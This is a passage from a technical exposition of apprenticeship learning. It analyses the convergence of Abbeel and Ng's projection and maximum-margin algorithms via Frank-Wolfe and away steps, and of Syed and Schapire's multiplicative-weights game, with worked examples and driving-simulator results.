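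Neither use requires the whole collection. By Carathéodory's theorem, any mix of points in k dimensions can be rewritten as a mix of at most k+1 of them. With 64 features, 65 policies are therefore enough, however many the loop has produced. If the best mix does not match the target exactly, k policies suffice, because the nearest point then lies on a face of the collection's convex hull, which has at most k−1 dimensions. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations on their driving simulator, which had 15 features, and then chose policies by inspection. Reducing the collection to 16 policies would have left them about half as many to inspect.

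The principle extends beyond finite state spaces. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study a general class of models in which every run eventually stops. They prove that a finite mix of deterministic policies can match the totals of any policy, and they characterize the smallest number of policies the mix needs. A discounted problem can be put in this form by treating discounting as a chance of stopping at each step.

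### Why the loop ends: the iteration bound

Let dᵢ be the distance to the target after i planning calls, and let D be the diameter of the polytope of attainable feature expectations, meaning the largest distance between any two of its points. The proof concerns one step of the projection algorithm when the target is attainable.

Place the origin at the current point μ̄. Let q be the target and p the new policy's feature expectations, both as seen from there, so that ‖q‖₂ = dᵢ. By Pythagoras, the point nearest to q on the line through the origin and p has squared distance

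dᵢ₊₁² = ‖q‖₂² − (p·q)²/‖p‖₂².

The new policy is optimal for the weights q, and the target is attainable, so p·q ≥ q·q = dᵢ². The length of p is at most D, because both p and the origin lie in the polytope. Together these give

dᵢ₊₁² ≤ dᵢ²(1 − dᵢ²/D²) ≤ dᵢ² · D²/(D² + dᵢ²).

Abbeel and Ng use the last expression. It also holds for maximum margin, since that algorithm searches all mixes of the collected policies, including those on this line.

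Every feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the polytope fits inside a k-dimensional cube with sides of that length. The cube's diagonal is √k/(1−γ), so D² ≤ k/(1−γ)². The lemma in the conference paper limits the distances to k/(1−γ) and so has k², which is inconsistent with the k in the proof of the theorem. The lemma's limit is true but looser than necessary, and would put k² into the iteration bound.

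As long as the distance is above ε, each planning call multiplies it by at most 1/√(1 + ε²/D²). The starting distance is at most D, so the distance falls to ε after at most about

(2D²/ε²) · ln(D/ε)

calls. Substituting √k/(1−γ) for D gives Abbeel and Ng's theorem: both algorithms stop after

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

iterations. The number of states does not appear in this bound, though it does affect the cost of each planning call.

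The logarithm comes from applying the slow progress near the end to the whole run. When the distance is large, a step shrinks it by a larger factor. Taking reciprocals in the inequality above makes this visible:

1/dᵢ₊₁² ≥ 1/dᵢ² + 1/D².

Each call adds at least 1/D² to the reciprocal of the squared distance. After T calls the distance is therefore at most D/√(T+1), so D²/ε² calls are always enough to bring it below ε.

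With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, D is at most 800. The bound with the logarithm is about 56,000 planning calls, and the bound without it is 6,400. Reserving half of ε for sampling error means the distance has to fall to 5, which raises the bound without the logarithm to 25,600.

### Projection as the Frank-Wolfe method

Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm in a different way. They noticed that the projection algorithm is an instance of a general method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956.

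The Frank-Wolfe method minimizes a smooth convex function h over a convex set. At the current point x, it replaces h with its linear approximation and finds a point y in the set that minimizes this approximation. It then moves x some way toward y. Every point between x and y is in the set because the set is convex, so the method never has to solve the often difficult problem of projecting an outside point back onto the set.

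For apprenticeship learning, the set is the polytope of attainable feature expectations, and the function is half the squared distance to the target:

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂².

The gradient of h at x is x − μ_E, so minimizing the linear approximation over the polytope means maximizing (μ_E − x)·y, which takes one planning call with weights μ_E − x. Choosing the step that minimizes h along the line gives the formula for λ. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the "projection algorithm", despite its name, avoids projection onto the polytope.

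The known analysis of the method shows that h is within 2D²/(T+1) of its minimum after T steps, so the algorithm makes O(k/((1−γ)²ε²)) planning calls. The analysis also covers targets that no policy attains. In that case, the algorithm converges to the attainable point nearest the target.

This problem had already been studied in geometry. *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) notes that Gilbert's algorithm for the distance between two convex hulls coincides with Frank-Wolfe, and that the related support vector machine problem is to find the widest separation between such hulls. Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms therefore solve the same geometric problem, finding the point of a polytope nearest to a target.

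Maximum margin's counterpart is the fully corrective version of Frank-Wolfe, which *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) describes. This version finds a new corner and then minimizes h over all mixes of the corners found so far. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi recommend the extra work when finding a corner takes a lot of computation. In apprenticeship learning, finding a corner requires a planning call.

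### The gridworld plot

Abbeel and Ng compared the two algorithms on their gridworld, giving both the expert's exact feature expectations. They plotted the distance to the expert over 30 iterations, averaged over 40 runs. The algorithms converged at similar speeds, and projection did slightly better.

This is consistent with the three-destination example. If both algorithms have collected the same policies, maximum margin's distance is never larger than projection's. But from the third planning call on, they may plan for different weights and collect different policies, and maximum margin's collection is not guaranteed to be better.

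The guaranteed advantage of re-optimizing the mix also depends on the number of features. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite a lower bound for all methods that add one corner per step. While the number of steps T is no larger than the dimension, the error h cannot in general fall faster than 1/T. Thirty iterations with 64 features are well inside that range, so re-optimizing has no guaranteed advantage there. The example had only two features, and two planning calls were enough to surround the expert.

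The plot also shows how loose the iteration bound is. Abbeel and Ng multiplied the distances by 1−γ, and their vertical axis ends at 0.04. On the same scale, the bound after 30 iterations is 8/√31, or about 1.44, which is larger than √2, the greatest distance possible on this grid, where the rescaled feature expectations always sum to 1. Using √2 for the diameter instead of the cube's diagonal of 8 reduces the sufficient number of planning calls for ε = 10 from 6,400 to 200. The factor k is therefore unnecessary on this grid, as it is for the number of demonstrations.

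### Away steps and a linear rate

The projection algorithm's long alternation between A and B is a well-known weakness of Frank-Wolfe, which Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi call zigzagging. It occurs when the solution lies on the boundary of the polytope, as an optimal expert's feature expectations do. The steps alternate between the corners of the face that contains the solution, and h falls only about as fast as 1/T.

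Wolfe's remedy, from 1970, is to let the method move away from a bad corner as well as toward a good one. Applied to apprenticeship learning, each iteration works as follows:

- The apprentice makes a planning call for the weights w = μ_E − μ̄, as before, and computes how steeply h falls in the direction of the new policy.
- Among the policies already in the mix, it finds the one that scores worst under w, and computes how steeply h falls when μ̄ moves directly away from it.
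- It takes the steeper direction and goes as far as reduces h, without letting any mixing probability become negative.

Moving away from a policy lowers its probability and raises the others in proportion. A step that lowers the probability to zero removes the policy from the mix and is called a drop step. A drop step may bring little progress, but at most half of all steps can be drop steps. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that only ordinary steps add policies to the mix, and each adds at most one. Finding the worst policy in the mix takes only inner products with stored vectors, so each iteration still needs one planning call.

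With this change, Zahavy and colleagues obtain a linear rate, meaning that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor in every iteration. For an attainable target,

h after T iterations ≤ (h at the start) · exp(−ρT), where ρ = C²/(8D²) ≥ (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

The number of planning calls then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The constant C is the facial distance of the polytope, which is the smallest distance between any face (a corner, an edge or a larger side) and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. In the three-destination triangle, the facial distance is 0.141, the distance from corner C to the side between A and B, and the diameter is 1.414.

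Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm converges linearly. It is the fully corrective method applied to h, and Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved in 2015 that this method has a linear rate, with ρ = C²/(4D²). The guaranteed rate is twice as fast as the one for away steps because the fully corrective method has no drop steps. Zahavy and colleagues describe their own algorithm as the first for apprenticeship learning with a linear rate, but the 2015 result already applied to maximum margin.

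In the example, the algorithms start from C and stop at distance 0.01. The table compares all three guarantees for this case with the number of planning calls the algorithms actually make.

| Algorithm | Calls that are enough, by the proof | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 19,900 | about 1,240 |
| Projection with away steps | 4,239 | 52 |
| Maximum margin | 2,120 | 2 |

With away steps, the first 51 iterations are the same as in plain projection, because moving away from C is not yet the steeper direction. It becomes the steeper direction when C's share of the mix has fallen to about a third, and a single away step then reduces the distance from 0.047 to 0.005.

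### Two experiments with away steps

Zahavy and colleagues compared projection with and without away steps on two small problems, averaging over 10 runs. They ran 100 iterations on a 5 by 5 grid with one rewarding cell, from which the agent returned to the start, and 50 on a simulated three-lane highway with one other car in view. The highway features were speed, collisions and driving off the road. The version with away steps got closer to the expert on both problems, and they describe its advantage as clear.

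They found an approximate policy for each set of weights with Q-learning, which learns from trial and error in the simulator. Each call ran for only 300 steps on the grid and 1,000 on the highway. They also estimated each policy's feature expectations from simulated runs. When they used more computation for both the learning and the estimates, the gap between the two versions grew, which suggests that rough planning hides part of the benefit. They also analyzed a version of plain projection for apprentices that can only estimate their own feature expectations. It has the same basic rate, and the number of simulated runs per iteration grows with the square of the iteration number.

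Neither experiment includes maximum margin, so the comparison that matters most for choosing an algorithm is missing. Maximum margin also makes one planning call per iteration, and its additional quadratic program is small, with one variable for each collected policy.

### What the facial distance can and cannot guarantee

How useful the linear rate is depends on the constant C/D, which is hard to find. Peña and Wirth (2026), in *Calculus of the Facial Distance*, note that exact values are known for only a few standard shapes and that even estimating it for a general polytope seems to be a significant challenge. They derive rules for how it changes when polytopes are combined or stretched, but none of these rules starts from transition probabilities. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound the constant in terms of the MDP's parameters.

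Computing the constant for the policies found so far does not help, because a policy that the apprentice has yet to discover can raise or lower it. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi had conjectured that adding a corner to a polytope never increases its facial distance. Peña and Wirth disprove this with a slightly distorted octahedron, whose facial distance falls from about 0.7 to almost zero when one of its six corners is removed.

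More features also weaken the guarantee. Deza, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Distance and Diameter*, prove that in n dimensions C/D is at most about √(2/n), and that only the regular simplex, the n-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, reaches the exact limit. The gridworld's 64 features allow a polytope of at most 63 dimensions, for which (C/D)² is at most 1/32. Even when it equals 1/32, away steps are guaranteed to halve the distance to the expert only after 355 planning calls. If a policy can switch every feature on or off independently, the polytope is a 64-dimensional cube, and the number of calls rises to about 45,000.

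The constant can be far smaller still. Rademacher and Shu (2020), in *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices*, study polytopes whose corners are random points, with the number of corners proportional to the dimension. As the dimension grows, the constant is exponentially small with a probability that does not vanish. For simplices with slightly perturbed corners, it is reasonably large with high probability. They add that these constants may overstate the slowdown, since one badly placed corner can make the constant tiny but would not slow an algorithm that never comes near it.

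The linear guarantee is therefore an improvement only at high precision. In the three-destination example, the bound for away steps is smaller than the bound for plain projection only if ε is below about 0.027, a fifth of the facial distance. Estimates of the target from demonstrations are rarely that accurate. The typical sampling error in this example is √(0.5/m) for m demonstrations, so it takes nearly 700 demonstrations to reduce the error to 0.027.

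## Syed and Schapire's game against the worst-case reward

Syed and Schapire see a drawback in matching the expert, which is that the apprentice can't do much better than the expert. In the three-destination example, the expert's coin flip gives feature values of (0.5, 0.5), while C gives (0.6, 0.6). If more of each feature is better, C beats the expert whatever the weights are. But both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, if started at C, move away from it to match the coin flip.

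To do better than the expert, the apprentice needs to know whether more of a feature raises or lowers the reward. Syed and Schapire assume that it knows this for every feature, and they replace matching the expert's feature expectations with a game against the worst-case reward.

### The apprentice, the adversary and the game value

Syed and Schapire assume that the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1 (the set of such weight vectors is called the simplex) and that the features lie between −1 and 1. Because no weight can be negative, the designer must give harmful properties a minus sign, so that more of every feature is better. The apprentice still does not know how much each feature matters relative to the others.

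The apprentice then looks for the mixed policy ψ that achieves

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

This is a two-player zero-sum game. The apprentice picks a mixed policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the reward weights that minimize that policy's value relative to the expert's. The adversary represents the apprentice's ignorance of the true weights w*. The game value v* is the largest advantage over the expert that the apprentice can guarantee under every allowed weighting, including the true one.

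The adversary has less choice than it seems. A weighted average of k numbers is never below the smallest of them, so the adversary can put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, therefore write the objective as

v* = max over π of min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ].

*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) uses the same reduction from infinitely many weightings to k features.

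The game can be written as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. Each entry is the policy's advantage over the expert in that feature. For Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, the table has 64 rows and 4^16,384 columns. The usual way to solve a game is a linear program over the whole table, which is impossible at this size. A different linear program reaches the same objective without the table. Syed and Schapire instead use an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that stores one weight per row and needs only a way to find the best column for given weights, which takes one planning call.

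### Why the game value is never negative

If v* were negative, the best worst-case policy could still lose to the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem rules this out. It states that the order of the two choices does not affect the value of the game:

max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) = min over w of max over ψ of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

On the right-hand side, the adversary chooses its weights w first. The apprentice then has an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and every such MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. This policy scores at least as high as the expert under w. The inner maximum is therefore at least 0 for every w, so v* is also at least 0.

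Syed, Bowling and Schapire give a shorter argument, which is that the apprentice could copy the expert and so make every gap 0. The 2007 paper uses a longer argument because its game allows only mixes of deterministic policies, while the expert may randomize in each state.

The game value v* is positive when some mixed policy exceeds the expert in every feature. In the three-destination example, C exceeds the expert by 0.1 in both features, so v* is at least 0.1. It cannot be larger, because under the weights (0.5, 0.5) the best destination is worth 0.6 and the expert 0.5. Syed and colleagues describe v* as a kind of insurance against bad experts, because it is sometimes large when the expert's value is small.

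### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The algorithm is called Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, or MWAL. It takes the estimate μ̂_E and a chosen number of iterations T, and works as follows:

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number between 0 and 1.
2. Give every feature a weight of 1.
3. Divide the weights by their sum to obtain w_t.
4. Make a planning call for the reward w_t·φ, which returns a policy π_t.
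5. Compute the feature expectations μ_t of π_t.
6. Give each feature i the score Gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μ_t,ᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
7. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power Gᵢ, and return to step 3 until there are T policies.
8. Return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The score in step 6 is the apprentice's advantage over the expert, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1−γ puts each total between −1 and 1, so the difference lies between −2 and 2, and the remaining arithmetic maps that range to 0 to 1. Since β is below 1, a higher score reduces a weight more. Weight therefore shifts toward the features on which the latest policy compares worst with the expert, and those features count for more in the next planning call.

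In the three-destination example, the initial weights are (0.5, 0.5), and C is the best destination. C beats the expert by the same amount in both features, so both weights shrink by the same factor and are equal again after step 3. Every later call therefore returns C. The resulting apprentice always goes to C and earns 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the expert's 0.5 under every allowed weighting.

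If we close the road to C, the weights start to change. A and B are then tied. Suppose the planner picks A, which scores 0.5625 on the first feature and 0.4375 on the second. With T = 100, β is about 0.895, and the weights become 0.4965 and 0.5035. B is now the better choice, and its scores make the weights equal again. The algorithm keeps alternating and, after 100 calls to the planner, returns an equal mix of A and B. Without C, no policy beats the expert on both features, so v* is 0 and MWAL ends up imitating the expert.

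### From the regret bound to the guarantee

The proof starts with the average regret of the weights, which is the average score w_t·G_t over the T iterations minus the lowest average that a single fixed w would have produced. The adversary tries to minimize the score, so a small regret means that no fixed w would have given a much lower average.

To bound the regret, Syed measures how far the current weights are from a fixed w by the relative entropy, RE(w‖w_t) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/w_t,ᵢ). Each update changes this quantity by a limited amount:

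RE(w‖w_{t+1}) − RE(w‖w_t) ≤ ln(1/β) w·G_t − (1−β) w_t·G_t.

The inequality follows from βˣ ≤ 1 − (1−β)x for x between 0 and 1, and from ln(1−x) ≤ −x. The relative entropy is at most ln k at the start, when all weights are equal, and it never becomes negative. Adding up all T updates therefore gives

(1−β) Σ w_t·G_t ≤ ln(1/β) Σ w·G_t + ln k.

With the value of β from step 1, the average regret is at most

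Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.

The number of features enters only through ln k, the greatest relative entropy that any weighting can have from equal weights.

Suppose for now that the apprentice knows μ_E exactly and makes no errors in planning or evaluation. Two inequalities then complete the argument:

v* ≤ (1/T) Σ w_t·(μ_t − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + 4Δ/(1−γ).

The first inequality holds because π_t is the best reply to w_t, and by the minimax theorem a best reply earns at least v*. The second is the regret bound with the rescaling in step 6 undone. The minimum is taken over a set that includes the true weights w*, so V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 4Δ/(1−γ).

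Syed and Schapire's theorem also covers an apprentice that has to approximate. With enough demonstrations, the mixed policy satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1−δ, provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε'(1−γ))²), where ε' ≤ (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1−γ))/3.

The four errors subtracted from ε are:

- **Planning, ε_P.** Each planned policy may fall short of the best one by this much. The proof compares it with the best policy only once.
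- **Evaluation, ε_F.** The computed feature expectations of a policy may be off by this much. The proof replaces the true totals with the computed ones and later changes them back, so this error counts twice.
- **Truncation, ε_H.** The proof switches twice between the expert's true and estimated totals, so the error from finite recordings also counts twice.
- **Features, ε_R.** The true reward may differ from the closest allowed weighted sum by up to this much in any state. The difference can recur at every step, hence the factor 1/(1−γ), and it can affect both the apprentice and the expert.

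With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a planning error of 1, evaluation and truncation errors of 0.5 each, and a feature error of 0.01 together account for half of ε. The feature error is the smallest of these numbers but contributes 2 of the 5 units. Halving ε' quadruples both the number of planning calls and the number of demonstrations.

If k = 64, ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and all four of these errors are zero, then ε' = ε/3 and the formula gives 16,844 iterations. The printed proof does not support this number, because it divides by 1−γ when converting the scores back to feature totals but omits the factor of 4 from the rescaling. Restoring that factor makes the sufficient number of iterations 16 times larger, about 270,000. A sharper standard regret bound for the same update, based on Hoeffding's lemma, reduces this to about 47,000. All three bounds depend on k, ε and γ in the same way.

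### How much faster is it than the projection algorithm?

Syed and Schapire present the drop from k log k iterations to log k as a tremendous saving when there are many features. The fairer comparison is between k and log k, because the logarithm in k log k isn't essential. The Frank-Wolfe analysis removes it, and Syed's thesis gives a simple alternative that avoids it, the Blackwell algorithm. This algorithm plans for the difference between μ_E and the plain average of all feature expectations so far, returns the policies in equal proportions, and needs k/(ε(1−γ))² planning calls. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, still derive k log k for a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with approximate planning.

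The constants also matter. The table assumes that ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and that the apprentice knows the expert's feature expectations exactly, so all of the error ε can come from optimization.

| Planning calls that are enough | 64 features | 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, with the logarithm | 56,000 | 1.2 million |
| Projection or Blackwell, without the logarithm | 6,400 | 102,400 |
| MWAL, printed formula | 1,872 | 3,120 |
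| MWAL, with the factor 4 restored | 29,944 | 49,907 |
| MWAL, with the sharper regret bound | 5,364 | 8,940 |

At 64 features, MWAL's advantage over the projection algorithm is small even with the sharper bound. At 1,024 features it is more than tenfold.

The two methods also cover different sets of rewards. The projection algorithm covers every weight vector of Euclidean length at most 1, with positive or negative entries, while MWAL covers only nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Syed and Schapire show how to include negative weights by adding the negative of each feature, plus a feature that is always 0 to absorb unused weight. This turns 64 features into 129 and raises ln k from 4.16 to 4.86, so the number of iterations grows by 17%. MWAL therefore still needs fewer iterations under Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

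MWAL's advantage over the projection algorithm disappears if the weights only need to have Euclidean length at most 1. A gap of ε in each coordinate can then produce a gap of √k·ε in value, so MWAL would have to aim for ε/√k. Its bound on the number of iterations then grows in proportion to k log k, which is worse than the projection algorithm's k. Zahavy and colleagues likewise attribute the log k to the geometry of the simplex, where relative entropy is a better measure of distance than Euclidean length.

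Halving ε takes four times as many planning calls with either method. According to Zahavy and colleagues, methods built on a regret bound, like MWAL, cannot improve on this 1/ε² rate, but away steps can improve on it when the goal is Euclidean matching.

### Negated features restore imitation

The negated features also prevent the apprentice from beating the expert. Suppose the list contains both φᵢ and −φᵢ. If the apprentice exceeds the expert by d in the first, it falls short by d in the second. An optimal apprentice exceeds the expert by at least v* in every feature, and v* is at least 0, so d must be 0 and the apprentice matches the expert in φᵢ. Syed proves this for any feature that appears with both signs, and proves that v* is then 0.

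In the three-destination example, adding −φ₁ and −φ₂ turns C's advantages of 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The adversary puts its weight on a negated feature, so C does worse than the expert by 0.1. The apprentice can now do no better than match (0.5, 0.5), for example by going to A and B equally often. MWAL could beat the expert before because it knew the signs of the features. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes MWAL as minimizing the largest gap between the apprentice's totals and the expert's, which is true of the version with negated features, but only shortfalls count when MWAL uses just the original features.

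A designer who doubts the sign of only one feature's weight can add the negative of that feature alone. If the second feature is the doubtful one, the vehicle can go to A in one run out of six and to C in the other five. Its totals are (0.667, 0.5), which match the expert's in the doubtful feature and beat it by 0.167 in the other. But v* is still 0, because the doubtful feature and its negative cannot both improve. This policy therefore scores no higher than plain imitation under the worst-case objective, and the theorem does not guarantee that MWAL will find it.

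An apprentice that knows the sign of every reward weight still cannot always beat the expert. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, every region's weight is zero or positive, so the apprentice could be told all the signs. But the 64 regions' totals always sum to 100, so more time in one region means less in another, and no policy can exceed the expert in all of them. The game value is therefore 0, and an optimal apprentice has to match the expert's totals exactly, even without negated features.

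Syed and colleagues describe the number of features as a measure of the apprentice's knowledge. With one feature, the apprentice knows the reward and can maximize it. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, it knows almost nothing about which policies are better, so its only safe choice is to copy the expert's occupancy measure.

### What happens if a sign is wrong

The optimal apprentice is ahead of the expert by at least v* in every feature, so if the true reward is −φᵢ for one of them, the apprentice does worse than the expert by at least v*. A large game value therefore also means a large loss if the assumed sign of a feature's weight is wrong. In the example, if the true reward is −φ₁, an apprentice that always goes to C gets 0.1 less reward than the expert, while one that matched the expert would lose nothing.

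The theorem counts a wrong sign as a feature error, but in the example this error is so large that every policy satisfies the guarantee. For any nonnegative weights summing to 1, the modeled reward at C differs from −φ₁ by at least 1.2. The corresponding term in the bound, 2ε_R/(1−γ), is 4.8, while no two policies differ in value by more than 1 under this reward.

More demonstrations do not correct the mistake either. They make the estimate of the expert's totals more accurate, but the algorithm still counts any increase over those totals as an improvement. Negating the doubtful features protects against this loss but gives up the possible gain from them.

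### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL and the projection algorithm in a small driving simulator with random traffic on a three-lane highway. The simulator had three features, each coded so that higher values were better. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 0.5 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 0.5 otherwise. The speed feature was 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

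Syed and Schapire designed two experts. The fast expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The bad expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose. The table also includes a run of MWAL without an expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, after the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
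| MWAL, after the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, after the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, after the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced the behavior of both experts, including their crashes. MWAL improved on the bad expert in all three features, so the game value in that case was positive. This counts as an improvement only if the signs assumed for the features are correct. In a demolition derby, where the aim is to hit other cars, the same demonstrations would be good, and MWAL would have discarded the behavior they showed.

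From the fast expert's demonstrations, MWAL learned a policy that kept the top speed and had fewer than half as many collisions as the expert. The policy did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would earn less than the expert.

A likely explanation for this result is that the multiplicative update never reduces a weight all the way to zero. While any weight remains on the collision feature, an exact planner chooses the safer of two policies that are equally good in speed and staying on the road. The guarantee does not explain the result. The fast expert already has the highest possible speed total, so no policy can beat it in every feature, and v* is 0. A policy that crashed as often as the expert would also have satisfied the theorem.

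Syed gives a more formal account using lexicographically optimal policies, which first maximize the smallest gap to the expert, then the second smallest, and so on. He proves that the policies MWAL plans converge to such an optimum if no two of the optimum's gaps are equal. That condition fails for the fast expert, because no policy can beat it in speed or in staying on the road, so both of these gaps are 0.

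In another experiment, Syed measured how much MWAL gains when v* is 0. He used three experts, each the best possible in one feature and mediocre in the other two. He averaged the values over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

| Expert's strength | Expert's average value | MWAL's average value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 |

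When all of the true weight was on the expert's strongest feature, the two drivers were equal, as the theory predicts. If the random weights were drawn uniformly from those summing to 1, no policy could average more than 6.67, and these averages are higher. Syed apparently did not rescale the weights to sum to 1, but this does not affect which driver is better.

### Learning without an expert

If there are no demonstrations, the apprentice can set μ_E to zero and run MWAL unchanged. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

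v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·μ(ψ).

The same number of iterations is enough without an expert, and there are no errors from observing one. The game's value can now be negative, because the apprentice's reward is no longer compared with that of an expert it could imitate.

In the driving simulator, this version drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but a slow car that never crashed or left the road would have the same worst-case value as this medium-speed car. This is because the collision and off-road features never exceed 0.5, and even the slowest speed scores 0.5. The choice of medium speed again comes from the way the algorithm works.

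*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the same objective for problems with several known rewards. In one of its examples, no policy can earn more than 1 under the first reward, and one policy earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. That policy has a worst-case value of 1, the same as a policy that earns only 1 under both.

Changing a feature's units can also change the best policy, with or without an expert. Syed asks whether a car would drive faster if its designer measured speed in kilometers per hour instead of miles per hour. In the three-destination example without an expert, the best worst-case policy is to go to C, where both totals are 0.6. If the first feature's numbers are halved, the best policy goes to A in 37.5% of runs and to C in the rest, which makes both totals 0.375. With the coin-flipping expert as a reference, the same change sends the vehicle to A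 in only 6.25% of runs. When there is an expert, the optimal apprentice still does no worse than the expert in any feature.

Later methods keep the game but change how each player updates. In MWAL, the policy is the best response to the current weights, while the weights change gradually. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes the projection algorithm as the reverse, with weights that are the best response to the current mix of policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also computes the worst-case reward exactly and improves the policy by small gradient steps. In its traffic environment, the adversary weights velocity, acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The method's guarantee is weaker than MWAL's because it converges only to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring little improvement.

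Multiplicative weights also keep the dependence on the number of rewards logarithmic when the goal is a separate policy for each reward. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) study a learner that knows M rewards but not the transition model. Their algorithm shifts its exploration toward the rewards for which its upper and lower estimates of a policy's value are furthest apart. It finds a near-optimal policy for every reward, and the number of trial runs grows with log M, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Running a separate learning algorithm for each reward would multiply the number of runs by M.

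## What the learned weights reveal about the expert's reward

The maximum-margin, projection and MWAL algorithms plan for a new set of reward weights in every iteration. These weights can be very misleading about the expert's priorities even when the algorithm reaches a good policy.

### Opposite weights, same policy

In the three-destination example, A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.6). The expert chooses between A and B with equal probability. The maximum-margin algorithm always ends with an equal mix of A and B, but the reward weights it plans for depend on its first policy.

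| First policy | Weights in the planning calls |
|---|---|
| Go to A | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Go to B | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Go to C | (−0.71, −0.71), then (−0.83, −0.55) |

An apprentice that starts at A has too much of the first feature and too little of the second, so it penalizes the first and rewards the second. If it starts at B, it does the reverse.

The returned mix need not be optimal for any of the weights that produced it. In the run that starts at A, B scores 0.71 under the only weights used, while the equal mix scores 0.

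The expert's coin flip is optimal only if the two true weights are equal and not positive. If they were unequal, A and B would not tie, and if they were positive, C would be better. So an optimal expert that cares about the features at all dislikes both equally, and the first planning call of the run from C uses weights of this kind. But the expert may instead be a poor one that likes both features and has overlooked C. In that case both weights in that call have the wrong sign, and the apprentice still earns exactly what the expert earns.

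If the expert sometimes goes to C as well, its feature expectations lie inside the triangle, where only the weights (0, 0) make them optimal. MWAL's weights are no better as estimates, since in this example they stay at (0.5, 0.5) whatever the expert's reward is.

### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment gives an example of such weights in a larger problem. The car travels at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features indicate its lane, counting the two off-road strips as lanes. The other ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision.

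One of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars.
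- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars.

For three of the styles, the table shows the share of time each feature was active and the weights that produced the policy Abbeel and Ng chose by inspection after 30 iterations.

| | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, expert | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.066 |
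| Nice, apprentice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 | 0.076 |
| Nice, weights | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty, expert | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| Nasty, apprentice | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Nasty, weights | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane, expert | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
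| Middle lane, apprentice | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
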